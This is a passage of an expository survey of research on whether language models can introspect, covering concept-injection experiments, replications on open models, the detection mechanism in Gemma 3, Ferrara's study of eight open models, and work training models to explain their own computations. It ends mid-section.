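Another of Lindsey's experiments tested whether a model consults its earlier activations when it hasn't been told about injections. He showed the model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. He then replaced the model's answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually said it was an accident.

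The model could have reached this conclusion by rereading the sentence and working out that "bread" was an unlikely answer, or by checking the word against what it had already computed it was about to say. To tell these apart, Lindsey injected the concept of bread while the model was reading the sentence, before the forced word. The model then disowned the word less often. Lindsey also injected an unrelated concept, to control for the effect of intervening at all. Injecting bread after the forced word did not have the same effect as injecting it before. The model's answer therefore depended on its activations from before the word appeared, and not only on the text.

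When the model accepted a forced word, it also made up a reason why the word had come to mind, much as the people in the photograph study explained why they had chosen a picture they had rejected. In the published example with "bread", the model called its own explanation strange and backed away from it.

This effect was strongest when the concept was injected at a layer slightly over halfway through Opus 4.1. Injecting it at the layer that worked best for detecting injected thoughts did not produce the effect, so the model probably uses different mechanisms in the two experiments.

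Lindsey also asked models to think about aquariums while writing out a given sentence that had nothing to do with them. He measured how closely the activations on the sentence's tokens aligned with the vector for "aquariums" and with vectors for unrelated words. They aligned more closely with the "aquariums" vector. When he told the models not to think about aquariums, this alignment was weaker but usually still closer than with the unrelated words' vectors. Promising a reward for thinking about aquariums had about the same effect as telling the models to think about them.

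In Opus 4.1, the trace of aquariums had disappeared by the final layer, so it had practically no effect on the text. This result can be reconciled with the neurofeedback experiments, in which models could hardly change a score while repeating a sentence. Those models had to discover what the score measured, whereas this prompt contains the word "aquariums", which attention can carry forward to later tokens. Lindsey doesn't find this part surprising and says the task may not require introspection. The model also makes no report about its state, so the experiment shows that an instruction can change activations without changing the text, but not whether the model can describe the change.

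### Detecting a thought without knowing what it is

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the main experiment on two large open models. They used Lindsey's 50 words and 771 others, and counted how often the model detected an injection separately from how often it named the concept.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Detected an injection, at the best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
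| Named the concept, at the best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms in sham trials | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| "Apple" as a share of wrong names | 74.8% | 21.3% |

These rates exclude incoherent answers. There were few sham trials, and a model with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would still produce no false alarms in 30 trials about a fifth of the time. The grading of names was lenient (it accepted "hamburger" for "food", for example), so the real gap between detecting a concept and naming it may be wider.

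When the models guessed wrong, they tended to name common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever concept Lederman and Mahowald had injected. If the models could detect which concept was present, even their wrong guesses should be related to it. Qwen may treat "apple" as a typical word, since it gives "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to name a word with no injection. Llama gives it only 0.01%, so its tendency to guess "apple" after an injection remains unexplained.

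The continuing injection may also explain the correct names, because it pushes the model towards the concept at every token, including the one where the model has to supply a name. The model may write "bread" for the same reason that it wrote "love" in Lindsey's example. To test this, Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the last token of the question, before Qwen started its answer. Detection hardly changed, so Qwen can detect an injection that has already stopped. But when they had injected at layer 50 or later, Qwen mentioned the concept much less often than with a continuous injection, so many of its correct names depend on the continuing push. For injections at layers 20 to 40, stopping early made no significant difference to how often Qwen mentioned the concept.

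Two further experiments support the same conclusion. In one, Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's "Ok" near the start of the conversation with the concept word, such as "Bread". This raised the rate of correct names more than the rate of detection at every layer, and still produced no false alarms. In the other, they measured how soon Qwen gave a name. Wrong names came after about 12 words, while correct ones came after about 15 words for the earliest layer tested and 43 for the latest, as if the model gave its default guess early unless the planted concept had time to override it.

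Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people who explain their behaviour without having observed its causes. There is good evidence that detecting and naming are separate in these two models, but we can't tell from Lindsey's 20% whether they are also separate in Claude, because he counted only answers that did both. Lindsey doesn't consider naming the impressive part either, because he expects a model that has said it detects a thought to then talk about the concept, as models generally do when their activations are pushed towards one.

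### Saying yes to hands and cows

Like Lindsey, Lederman and Mahowald asked plain questions and found little general tendency to say yes. But an injection might still make a model agree with strange claims that resemble the injection prompt, so they tested that too.

They kept the wording that mentioned half of the trials but changed what the model was supposed to detect. With strong injections at layer 30, Qwen claimed in 29% of coherent answers to feel that it had hands, and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. The detection rate for injected thoughts at that layer averaged 53.9%. A tendency to accept odd claims could therefore explain a good part of the detections, but not all of them.

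In a harder control, the researchers injected a concept into Qwen while showing it a transcript, and asked whether somebody had injected a thought into the model in the transcript. At many layers, Qwen answered yes about as often as when asked about itself. It had no evidence about the other model, so its answers about itself at those layers are not good evidence of introspection.

At some early layers, Qwen said yes much more often when the question was about itself than when it was about another model. Lederman and Mahowald first took this as a sign that Qwen had direct access to its own state, but later lost confidence in that interpretation. The question about the other model came in a much longer prompt, and when they put the question about Qwen into a similarly long prompt, its detection rate also fell. When both prompts were short, the difference was smaller but often remained. The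 remaining effect depends heavily on the wording.

### How Gemma 3 detects an injection

Some of the remaining doubts about a "yes" concern the mechanism behind it, which researchers can examine in an open model. Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, traced this mechanism in Google's Gemma 3 27B in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62, and the model detected about 39% of the injections, with no false alarms.

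They used transcoders to look for features, as in the study of addition, and found two groups that matter. "Gate" features in layers 45 to 61 push the model towards answering "No" and are most active when there is no injection. "Evidence carriers", mostly in the layers just after the injection, become more active as the injection gets stronger. Each responds to changes in particular directions. Some are related to the injected concept, such as features for geological terms when the concept is granite, and others respond to interjections and informal changes of topic.

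The process then works like this:

1. The injected vector activates some of the evidence carriers, which ones depending on the concept.
2. The evidence carriers suppress the gates.
3. If the gates become quiet enough, the model no longer gives its default "No" and reports a thought.

Macar and colleagues tested this by setting the strongest gates back to their normal levels while leaving the injection in place, which reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' activations from trials with an injection into trials without one, the model reported a thought up to 25.1% of the time. Switching off the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate. But removing a small number of the hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers made little difference to detection.

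The gates affected naming much less. To measure naming separately, the researchers began the model's answer for it with the claim that it detected a thought about something. Resetting the gates reduced correct names only from 57.7% to 46.2%. This agrees with what Lederman and Mahowald found in other models by changing the prompt and the timing.

The work on Gemma also discusses whether injections merely push a model towards "yes". Macar and colleagues report that Godet (2025) tested another open model, Mistral-22B, and found that injections shifted its answer towards "yes" about as much when it was asked whether 1+1=3 as when it was asked about injected thoughts. But Godet also found that the model could detect injections better than chance in a task without a yes-or-no answer.

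If Gemma detected some concepts only because their vectors pushed it towards answering "yes", reversing one of those vectors should stop the detection. Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that Gemma detected well and injected the difference between their vectors, first in one direction and then in the other. In 23.3% of these pairs, the model reported a thought both times. A single "yes" direction cannot produce this result, but a detector that responds to unusual activations in either direction can. The researchers also found one direction that explained a good deal of the variation between concepts, so a push towards "yes" probably contributes.

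Gemma acquired this ability after its initial training on text. Before any chat training, the model claimed to detect a thought in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers have published versions from successive stages of training, the ability first appeared after direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of answers to train the model to favour the better one. Training the model only to imitate good answers did not produce the ability.

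Chat training also seems to suppress what the model can report. Macar and colleagues removed the activation direction that makes Gemma refuse requests. At a lower injection strength, this raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. They also trained a single vector that, when added on every trial, raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts it had not been trained on, with no false alarms.

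*Latent Introspection* (2026), by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, found a similar gap between what a model can detect and what it says. As Macar and colleagues describe the study, the researchers injected a concept into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model only during the first part of a conversation and asked about it afterwards, so the model had to rely on what it had stored. The model almost always denied noticing anything, although its middle layers contained signs of detection. Telling it accurately how introspection could work in such a model raised the detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%.

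Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found that the stored activations still contained enough information to pick the injected concept from a list. This could mean models have more access to the content than Lederman and Mahowald think. Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection can make a concept more likely long after it ends, without the model recognising the concept as an injected thought.

### When a prompt does the work of an injection

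Gemma's detector responds to unusual activations, which can have causes other than an injection. Singh and colleagues tested whether models can tell an injection from these other causes. They added a third kind of trial, the "gaslight" condition, in which a prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept such as sushi and must bring it up in every answer. This pushes the model towards the concept without an injection.

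The models first chose between an injected thought and no injected thought. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B detected a fair share of the injections with few false alarms, much as Claude did. But they also often reported an injected thought when there was only the prompt. Gemma 3 27B reported a thought in 10.9% of trials with an injection and 48.5% of trials with only the prompt.

A model that has just read that it can't stop thinking about sushi might reasonably consider "injected thought" the closer of two bad options. Singh and colleagues therefore offered "prompt manipulation" as a third answer. With one wording, Llama 3.1 70B answered as follows:

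| What the researchers did | Model answered: nothing | Injected thought | Prompt manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Used only the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

The model reported some kind of manipulation in 78% of the trials with an injection, compared with 34% of the trials where the researchers had done nothing. But it attributed nearly half of the injections it detected to the prompt, even though reading the prompt would have ruled that out. With the other wording, it performed near chance and chose "injected thought" too often. None of the other models could reliably tell the two kinds of manipulation apart.

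Singh and colleagues conclude that success with two options does not show that a model is tracking changes to its activations, because a general sensitivity to anything irregular would produce the same answers. They don't claim that models lack introspection, and they note that passing the test with three options would still not satisfy their second-order condition.

The objection is strong for the models Singh and colleagues tested, but it is unclear how strongly it applies to Claude, which they could not test because nobody outside Anthropic can alter its activations. They also used whichever layer and strength gave the most accurate detection, and for Llama 3.1 70B the best layer was layer 2. A vector added that early passes through almost the whole model, and its effect may closely resemble that of a different word in the input. Confusing such an early injection with a prompt would be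 less surprising than confusing one made two-thirds of the way through the model, where Lindsey's worked best. Running the prompt-only condition on Claude would show whether the objection applies to it.

Even if Claude failed that test, its reports would still depend on a change in its activations that isn't visible in the text. According to Macar and colleagues, Morris and Plunkett, who raised the problem of causal bypassing, consider detection the strongest existing test against it, because a vector for "bread" has no direct connection to the idea of having been injected. The reports are therefore grounded, but in something less specific than their wording suggests, since "I detect an injected thought" may mean only that something is out of place.

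### Noticing tampering and describing ordinary reasoning

A detector of this kind responds only to something abnormal. Claude 3.5 Haiku was working normally when it added 36 and 59 by combining a rough total with a last digit, so gates like Gemma's would have stayed active and the model would have had nothing to report. But a user who asks how the model got 95 wants to know about that method.

An explanation of reasoning also has to contain much more information than a yes-or-no answer. It must identify the steps, put them in order and leave out plausible steps that did not take place. In concept injection, the model only has to report one concept, which the experimenter keeps active while the model answers. The open models usually got even that wrong. A model could become very good at detecting injections and still explain its arithmetic incorrectly, for example by saying that it carried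 the 1 when it did not.

A model could also describe its ordinary reasoning well without being able to detect an injection. Since models never encounter injections during training, the mechanism that detects them must have developed for some other purpose, and Lindsey doesn't know what that purpose is. He does suggest one for the mechanism that detects a forced word, because tracking how likely each word was can help a model predict the text that follows and recognise when a user has inserted words into its response.

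The forced-word test is closer to ordinary use than the question about injected thoughts, because users sometimes write part of a model's answer for it, and the model can say that it didn't mean those words without being told to look inward. But it does this by comparing a word with what it had been about to say, which doesn't require knowing why it had been about to say it.

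## Eight open models asked whether their computation was altered

Claude and several large open models sometimes detected a concept that researchers had inserted into their activations. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, published in August 2026, Ferrara asked eight smaller open models the more general question of whether anything in their computation had changed. The models have 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and belong to seven families, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma. Their answers hardly differed between altered and unaltered runs, although simple probes could tell the two apart. The study is a preprint, which Ferrara's software page, *OWMI*, describes as under review.

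### One measurement from start to finish

Each measurement starts with a question from an existing benchmark, such as a school arithmetic problem. Ferrara runs the model on it normally and stores the result as a baseline. He then reruns the same text while altering one object inside the model, which can be the residual stream at one layer, an attention head, or a feature. He can set the object's values to zero, scale them, add noise, or replace them with other values. In most tests, he alters the residual stream at layer 16.

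The alteration affects chosen tokens of the prompt and ends before the model starts to write. In the main tests, Ferrara adds a question about the computation directly after the benchmark problem, so the model hasn't yet written an answer that might show signs of damage. The five such questions ask whether the computation changed, how confident the model is about that, where the change was, what kind of thing changed, and what the change removed. The model must reply in a fixed, machine-readable format.

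In some runs, the alteration also applies while the model reads the question about it. That could change how the model understands the question, so in other runs Ferrara removes the alteration before the question begins.

### What each control rules out

A model that always claims to notice something will be right about every altered run. Ferrara therefore pairs each altered run with a sham trial on the same benchmark question and gives credit only if the model's answers differ between the two.

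A model might also notice that its processing has gone wrong without having any access to the particular thing that changed. To test for this, Ferrara makes a random change at the same place. Earlier studies usually gave the random vector the same length as the real one, but a random direction mostly misses the directions a model uses, so at equal length it tends to do less damage. Ferrara instead matches the damage. He compares the model's probabilities for the next token with and without the change, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. He then adjusts the strength of the random change until:

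average divergence after the random change = average divergence after the targeted change

If a model reports both changes equally often, it is at most noticing a disturbance.

The third control is an observer, an unaltered copy of the model that reads only what the altered model read and wrote, and answers the same questions in the third person. If the altered model's answer to an arithmetic problem is gibberish, the observer can also infer that something went wrong, so a report counts as introspection only if it is more accurate than the observer's. This control added little in the main tests, because there was no answer for the observer to read.

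### Scoring with d-prime and AUROC

Ferrara scores the answers in two ways, both based on the hit rate H, the share of altered runs in which the model reports a change, and the false-alarm rate F, the same share for sham trials. The first score, d-prime, is:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The other score, AUROC, is the measure called AUC earlier: here, the chance that a random altered run scores higher than a random sham trial, with ties counting as half. For yes-or-no answers it works out as:

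AUROC = 0.5 + (H − F) / 2

Suppose three models each go through 100 altered runs and 100 sham trials:

| "Yes" in altered runs | "Yes" in sham trials | d′ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 60 | 40 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0 | 1.73 | 0.60 |

The model that always answers yes scores at chance because it does so whether or not its computation was altered. The other two models have the same AUROC, but the one that rarely answers yes has a much higher d-prime, and its "yes" is much stronger evidence of an alteration. That model's rates are close to those Lindsey found for Claude Opus 4.1, although he counted only answers that also named the concept.

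Because z(0) and z(1) are infinite, Ferrara counts 0 out of 100 as 0.5 and 100 out of 100 as 99.5. This makes d-prime unstable when a model rarely changes its answer. For example, Gemma 2 9B got a d-prime of 0.53 from 88 pairs, but its AUROC was 0.511, barely above the chance level of 0.5. Two "yes" answers in the altered trials and none in the sham trials would produce these scores.

### Answers that hardly change

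The study contains over 78,000 measurements. In the largest test, the AUROC was about 0.5007 across 11,216 pairs of altered and sham runs. The models reported a change more often in altered runs than in sham runs by 0.14 percentage points, or about 16 extra answers.

A result close to chance could mean that a study was too small to find an effect, so Ferrara used an equivalence test to estimate how large an effect the data still allowed. The test put the advantage over guessing below 0.15 percentage points of AUROC, which is far too small to be useful for monitoring a model.

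But the largest test covered only two of the eight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. In the test of all eight, each of the other six supplied between 10 and 88 pairs, so this tight limit does not apply to them. The two models also gave nearly constant answers:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a change in altered runs (test of all eight) | 0% | 94.9% |
| Reported a change in sham trials (test of all eight) | 0% | 89.5% |
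| AUROC of the answers (largest test) | 0.5005 | 0.5011 |
| Accuracy of a probe at layer 16 | 95.8% | 75.0% |

Thousands of answers from a model that almost always says no give a very precise estimate. They show that the model gives a fixed reply to this question, but they are weaker evidence of what it could report if asked differently.

The limit also depends on how Ferrara treats replies that his program could not read. He drops each one and its paired reply. If he instead counts unreadable replies as reporting no change, d-prime in the largest test moves from 0.004 to −0.12, because altered runs produce more of them. For the smallest model, whose replies were mostly unreadable, the same rule gives a d-prime of 0.83, an apparent success. Ferrara treats neither the negative nor the positive value as evidence of detection or its opposite. But this choice changes d-prime by much more than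 the sampling error that the equivalence test measures.

Ferrara took 19,520 further measurements in three of the models, altering other components and layers. He changed attention heads and features as well as the residual stream, at layers between 8 and 31. Detection stayed at chance, with an AUROC of 0.5036. When he asked which layer had been changed, the models declined to name one in 967 of 1,184 altered runs.

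The results for random changes fit the headline less well. GLM-4-9B reported a change in 38.0% of runs with a random change, compared with 6.7% of runs with the targeted one and 4 of 88 sham trials. Ferrara does not score random changes against sham trials, but the formula above would give an AUROC of about 0.67. He takes these answers as a sign that reports respond to disturbance in general. The random changes could also have made the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey checked for this by asking unrelated yes-or-no questions, but Ferrara did not. Still, GLM-4-9B apparently answered differently after some alterations, so its failure with the targeted change may not extend to others.

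### A trace in the activations and in the stated confidence

Ferrara trained a probe for each of the two main models on 144 sets of activations, half from altered runs, and tested it on 48 others. At layer 16, where he made the alteration, the probes were right in 95.8% of cases for Qwen and 75.0% for Mistral. He also retrained the probes 200 times on shuffled labels, and none of these versions did as well. At layers 20 and 24, probes for both models made no errors on the 48 test cases, so the trace was still present in the later layers, where the model prepares its answer.

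He also had to show that his questions and scoring could detect a model that reports alterations correctly. Following a method from *Steering Awareness* (2025), he trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B to report when the activations of the first three tokens had been replaced with a random direction. The trained model reported every alteration on 100 directions it had not seen in training, and it raised no false alarms. This gives a d-prime of 5.15, the highest possible with 100 altered and 100 unaltered trials. The result shows that the scoring can recognise a correct report, but it doesn't show that the ordinary models understood the question as the trained one did.

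One untrained model, Qwen2.5-7B, stated lower confidence on average when its computation had been altered. It answered "no change" in all 94 altered runs and 96 sham trials with a readable reply, but its average confidence in that answer was 0.62 in altered runs and 0.86 in sham trials. Someone who picked one run of each kind at random and guessed that the less confident one was altered would be right 64.7% of the time, counting ties as half (an AUROC of 0.647). The yes-or-no answers from the same runs had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, which is chance.

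Ferrara first described this as the model knowing when its report was correct, but later corrected himself. The model always said "no change", so it was correct only on sham runs, and its confidence only distinguished those from altered runs. Qwen's result was also the largest of eight, and Ferrara didn't adjust for having looked at all eight. He compared confidence on altered runs only with confidence on sham runs, so the model may become less confident after any disturbance, and perhaps about any question. Its confidence depends on the alteration to some extent, but the model may not have recognised that anything was altered.

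### Where the report fails

Ferrara concludes that the failure occurs between internal state and verbal report, because the activations contain information that is missing from the answers. The measurements support this in a weak sense. The alteration left a clear trace in the activations, but the model's yes-or-no answers reflected it only after training.

But a probe can succeed easily, even when the model itself can't identify the change, as Rubin, Timmel and colleagues show in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026). They gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, added a vector to the activations of one of them, and asked which one they had altered. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. Before training, when the model's weights were still random, a probe found the altered sentence in 37.2% of trials. After a small part of the training, the probe reached 98.3%, while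 the model's own answers were still no better than chance. By the end of initial training, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%.

An untrained network has learned nothing it could report, so a readable trace doesn't mean that a model has detected an alteration and failed to mention it. The probe also learns from labelled examples of altered and unaltered runs, which Ferrara's models never received. To answer correctly, a model would have to treat the trace as a sign of tampering, connect the question to that trace, and answer "yes" instead of giving its usual reply. It could fail at any of these steps.

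The larger Qwen model that usually denied noticing injections provides better evidence of a lost report. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) converted its intermediate activations directly into word probabilities, using the step the model normally applies only after its last layer. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. This suggests that the model came close to the correct answer before later processing weakened it. Ferrara's probes cannot show this because they detect any difference between altered and unaltered runs, even one unrelated to answering the question.

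Ferrara also argues that people who supervise AI systems should read activations, because the activations contain the signal. That works for alterations if someone can collect labelled examples of them. A supervisor who wants to know how a model reached an ordinary answer usually has no such labels, and Ferrara acknowledges that his results bear only indirectly on ordinary processing.

### What the study leaves untested

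Ferrara achieved the disruption-matched control for only one model. For Qwen2.5-7B, the random change's divergence was within 1.1% of the target, but for Mistral it was 41.2% too high. For the other six, he fixed only the length of the random vector, which is the weaker practice he had set out to replace. He also used only the weakest of three planned observers, an untrained copy of the same model. These gaps matter less because the result was negative. Both controls exist to stop a model from getting credit for the wrong reason, and no model beat the sham trials.

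Other gaps limit what the negative result covers. The planned test of delayed reports hid the earlier text from the model but involved no real delay. A test of whether models would mention an alteration without being asked produced no usable pairs. Ferrara could not score answers about what a change had removed, because zeroing a layer or a head doesn't remove a single nameable concept. He excluded a ninth model, Qwen3-14B, because only 5 of its 384 replies were usable. It wrote out its reasoning first and ran out of space before answering.

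### Why other studies found detection

Lindsey tested much larger models than Ferrara did, but size may not fully explain their different results. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* reports some success with models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. The researchers injected a concept at one of ten positions or nowhere, and asked the model which position they had changed. Average accuracy on the injected trials was 44% to 66%, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. Llama 3.1 8B, one of Ferrara's eight models, reached 44%, but it wrongly named a position in more than a third of the trials without an injection. The researchers had chosen the layer, the strength and the 300 easiest concepts to make success likely, while Ferrara did not adjust his alterations to make them easy to report.

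Large models don't always succeed either. A LessWrong post, *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, reports that a search over layers and injection strengths found no case meeting Lindsey's strict criteria. Lederman and Mahowald had found that the same model detected nearly a third of injections at its best layer, but they counted detections even when the model didn't correctly name the injected concept. Size probably helps, but it can't be the only explanation for the difference.

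The type of change seems to matter more. Ferrara mostly removed or scaled what was already in the activations, while most positive results come from adding a concept. In the study with ten positions, accuracy fell below chance when the researchers replaced the concept vectors with random ones of the same length. Adding a vector for "bread" may activate parts of the model that respond to an out-of-place topic, and removing part of the residual stream doesn't introduce such a topic.

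However, a model can detect a change that has no meaning. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models of 8 to 36 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers showed each model two sentences and disturbed its activations on one of them, either by setting random entries to zero (dropout) or by adding noise. When the disturbance was strong enough, every model picked the disturbed sentence at least about 80% of the time, and most did so every time. The researchers usually disturbed every layer, but disturbing only the first third worked slightly better.

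Rubin and colleagues also found that early changes were easier for their model to report. It detected 89.6% of altered sentences when they made the change at the first layer, but only 37.7% when they made it six layers later. Ferrara's main tests used layer 16, and his other tests used layer 8 or later. He may have missed the layers where changes are easiest to report, although Lindsey's injections worked best two-thirds of the way through Claude.

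The wording of the question also makes a large difference. A model that has learned to say no when in doubt can fail a yes-or-no question and still pick the right sentence when it has to choose. Fornasiere and colleagues found that Olmo 3.1 32B located disturbances reliably but rarely said yes when asked whether there had been one. Preference training had made it more reluctant to say yes to any question without a clear answer, but no less sensitive to the disturbance. Qwen2.5-7B may have answered "no change" every time for a similar reason. Ferrara did ask where the change was, but he wanted a layer number, and models have had little reason to learn which layer does what.

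Pearson-Vogel and colleagues compared 24 prompts for the same injections. Accuracy, averaged between trials with and without an injection, ranged from 50.1% (chance) to 84%. The best prompt asked vaguely whether a concept seemed salient and came with irrelevant filler text. In Llama 3.3 70B, a document explaining how introspection could work lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, although it had helped the Qwen model. Ferrara gave every model the same instructions, to act as a careful introspection assistant, so a model that failed might have done better with different instructions.

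Yes-or-no questions can also make a model seem to detect an injection when the injection has only made it more likely to say "yes", as Godet's test of Mistral-22B suggested. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found the same push towards "yes" in small models. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shift on the question about the injection had a correlation of 0.999 with the shift on an unrelated factual question. Asking a model to choose between altered and unaltered text avoids this problem.

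Llama 3.1 8B would be a good model for separating these explanations, because it failed Ferrara's test and passed two of the others. Researchers could give it two benchmark questions, make Ferrara's alteration while it reads one of them, and ask which question it was reading when they made the alteration. If it chose correctly but still answered the yes-or-no question at chance, the wording of the yes-or-no question would explain the failure. If it also failed to choose correctly, they could move the alteration to an earlier layer or replace it with a concept to see which change improves its answers.

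## Training models to report on their own internals

Qwen2.5-7B denied all of Ferrara's alterations before he trained it on the task and reported all of them afterward. Training can therefore make a model's reports more accurate, but it is harder to show that the trained reports are grounded in the model's internal activations.

### Reporting preferences that nobody stated

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) devised the experiment with fictional characters that Atkinson and colleagues later adapted. They fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, by training them further on new examples. Here too, each of 100 characters had random weights for five attributes. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos based on attributes that included size and ceiling height. The training examples included 50 choices by each character but never the weights.

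The researchers then had the models make 50 new choices for each character, to estimate which weights they had actually learned. For each attribute, they calculated how much the two options differed:

d = (value for option A − value for option B) / range of possible values

A logistic regression finds the five weights that best predict the choices from these differences. The higher this sum is, the more likely the model is to choose option A:

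w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + w₄d₄ + w₅d₅

For example, if a model keeps choosing the smaller of two otherwise similar condos, the regression gives size a negative weight. The correlation between the estimated and intended weights was 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to consider a choice as Macbeth and state only how heavily they weighted each attribute. The models could not work out the answer from their earlier choices, because they never saw a choice and a report in the same conversation. The reported weights correlated with the estimated ones as follows:

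| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Fine-tuned on the characters' choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Also fine-tuned on reports for other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

For the last row, the researchers trained the models on the correct weights of half the characters and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. Correlations of 0.54 and 0.74 account for about 29% and 55% of the variation in the weights. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

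Training on reports also helped with characters who weren't in the training examples, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, where the choices depended on what the models already assumed. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers take this as evidence that the training improved the models' general ability to explain their decisions. But the models may have improved partly by learning how to use the scale. A model might report 80 for noise because noise strongly affects its choices, even though those choices imply −80. Training examples with the right signs would correct that mistake without improving the model's access to its preferences.

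Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. Fine-tuning may have taught the models the choices and the reports separately, which would be causal bypassing. The data consist only of the models' choices and reports, so they can't show whether this happened.

### A model explaining itself and a model explaining another

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues measured facts about a target model's activations and trained a copy of the model to state them. They left the target unchanged and also trained other models to explain it. If a model has privileged access to its own internals, its copy should explain it better than the other models do.

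In one task, the researchers inserted a feature's vector into the explaining model's input, as if it were a token, and asked the model to describe what kind of text activates the feature. To score the description, they had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, compare it with a published label for the feature. They also had another model use the description to predict where in a text the feature would be active, then correlated those predictions with the feature's actual activity.

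In another task, the researchers copied an activation from one sentence into the target's run on another, and the explaining model had to say whether the target's answer would change and what it would be. The last task used multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "The answer is B", and the explaining model had to predict the target's answer if the hint were removed. On these two tasks, the explaining model was right in the following shares of cases:

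| Target and task | Trained copy of the target | Other trained model | Target without training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, copied activation | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, removed hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, copied activation | 48.6% | 41.7% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, removed hint | 63.8% | 56.7% | 8.1% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B each served as the target, with the other model used for comparison. On Llama's features, a copy of Llama scored 76.2 out of 100 and Qwen scored 70.3, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The copy also needed less training data. With 0.8% of the training features, it reached 71% of its final score, while Qwen reached 35% of its own.

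The untrained models' low scores may understate what they can do. Untrained Qwen predicted in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change the answer, so it was usually right when the answer stayed the same and almost always wrong when it changed. This pattern could reflect a tendency to deny outside influence as much as an inability to predict it.

### Shared representations as an explanation

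A model could be better than other models at explaining itself simply because it already uses the representations being explained. A direction that represents city names in Llama 3.1 8B will represent much the same thing in a copy of that model, while Qwen has to learn what it means. A separate model trained to translate activations into words also has to learn what they mean, and its success would not count as self-knowledge.

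The results on features support this explanation. Llama 3 8B, an earlier model with the same architecture and very similar training, scored 77.0 when it described the features of Llama 3.1 8B, slightly more than the copy of Llama 3.1 8B itself. Models generally did better the more closely their activations resembled the target's. Llama 3.1 70B has a similar architecture but is larger and uses vectors of a different length, so the researchers had to convert the target's vectors for it. Its score rose from 63.9 to 74.1 when they trained the conversion beforehand to align the two models' activations, so a similar architecture was not enough without this alignment.

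Something other than the copied activation must explain most of Qwen's advantage in predicting interventions. Li and colleagues retrained Qwen without giving it the activation, and its accuracy fell only from 64.0% to 59.9%, which is still higher than Llama's accuracy with the activation. In the task with hints, the explaining model is never given an activation, but Qwen can answer the question while ignoring the hint and report that answer. Llama can do the same, but its answer may differ from Qwen's because the two models make different mistakes.

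This is a form of privileged access, since an outsider can't reproduce Qwen's answers as easily, but it gives the model no insight into why it answers as it does. Plunkett and colleagues make the same point about an earlier study, *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), in which models trained to predict their own answers did so better than other models trained to predict those same answers.

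Even without special training, some models also have an advantage in explaining themselves. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps predict its behaviour. In all five model families, the model's own explanation helped more than another model's explanation of the same answer. But the other explanations came from outside the family, so the test does not show whether an explanation from another model in the same family would have helped just as much.

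### Explanations that follow a change in behaviour

Training a model to explain its behaviour can also change that behaviour. Li and colleagues trained copies of a model to describe the original, and by the end of training the copies may no longer have behaved like it. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) examined whether a trained model's explanations describe its old behaviour or its new one.

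Suppose the original model answers A when a hint suggests A, and B without the hint. The explanation in the training example is then that removing the hint would change the answer to B. After training, the model might answer B in both cases, so the correct explanation would now be that removing the hint would not change the answer. A model that gives this explanation describes its current behaviour correctly but contradicts the explanation it was trained on.

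The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of the original model and added a penalty for changes in its answers:

loss = error in the explanations + λ × change in the answers

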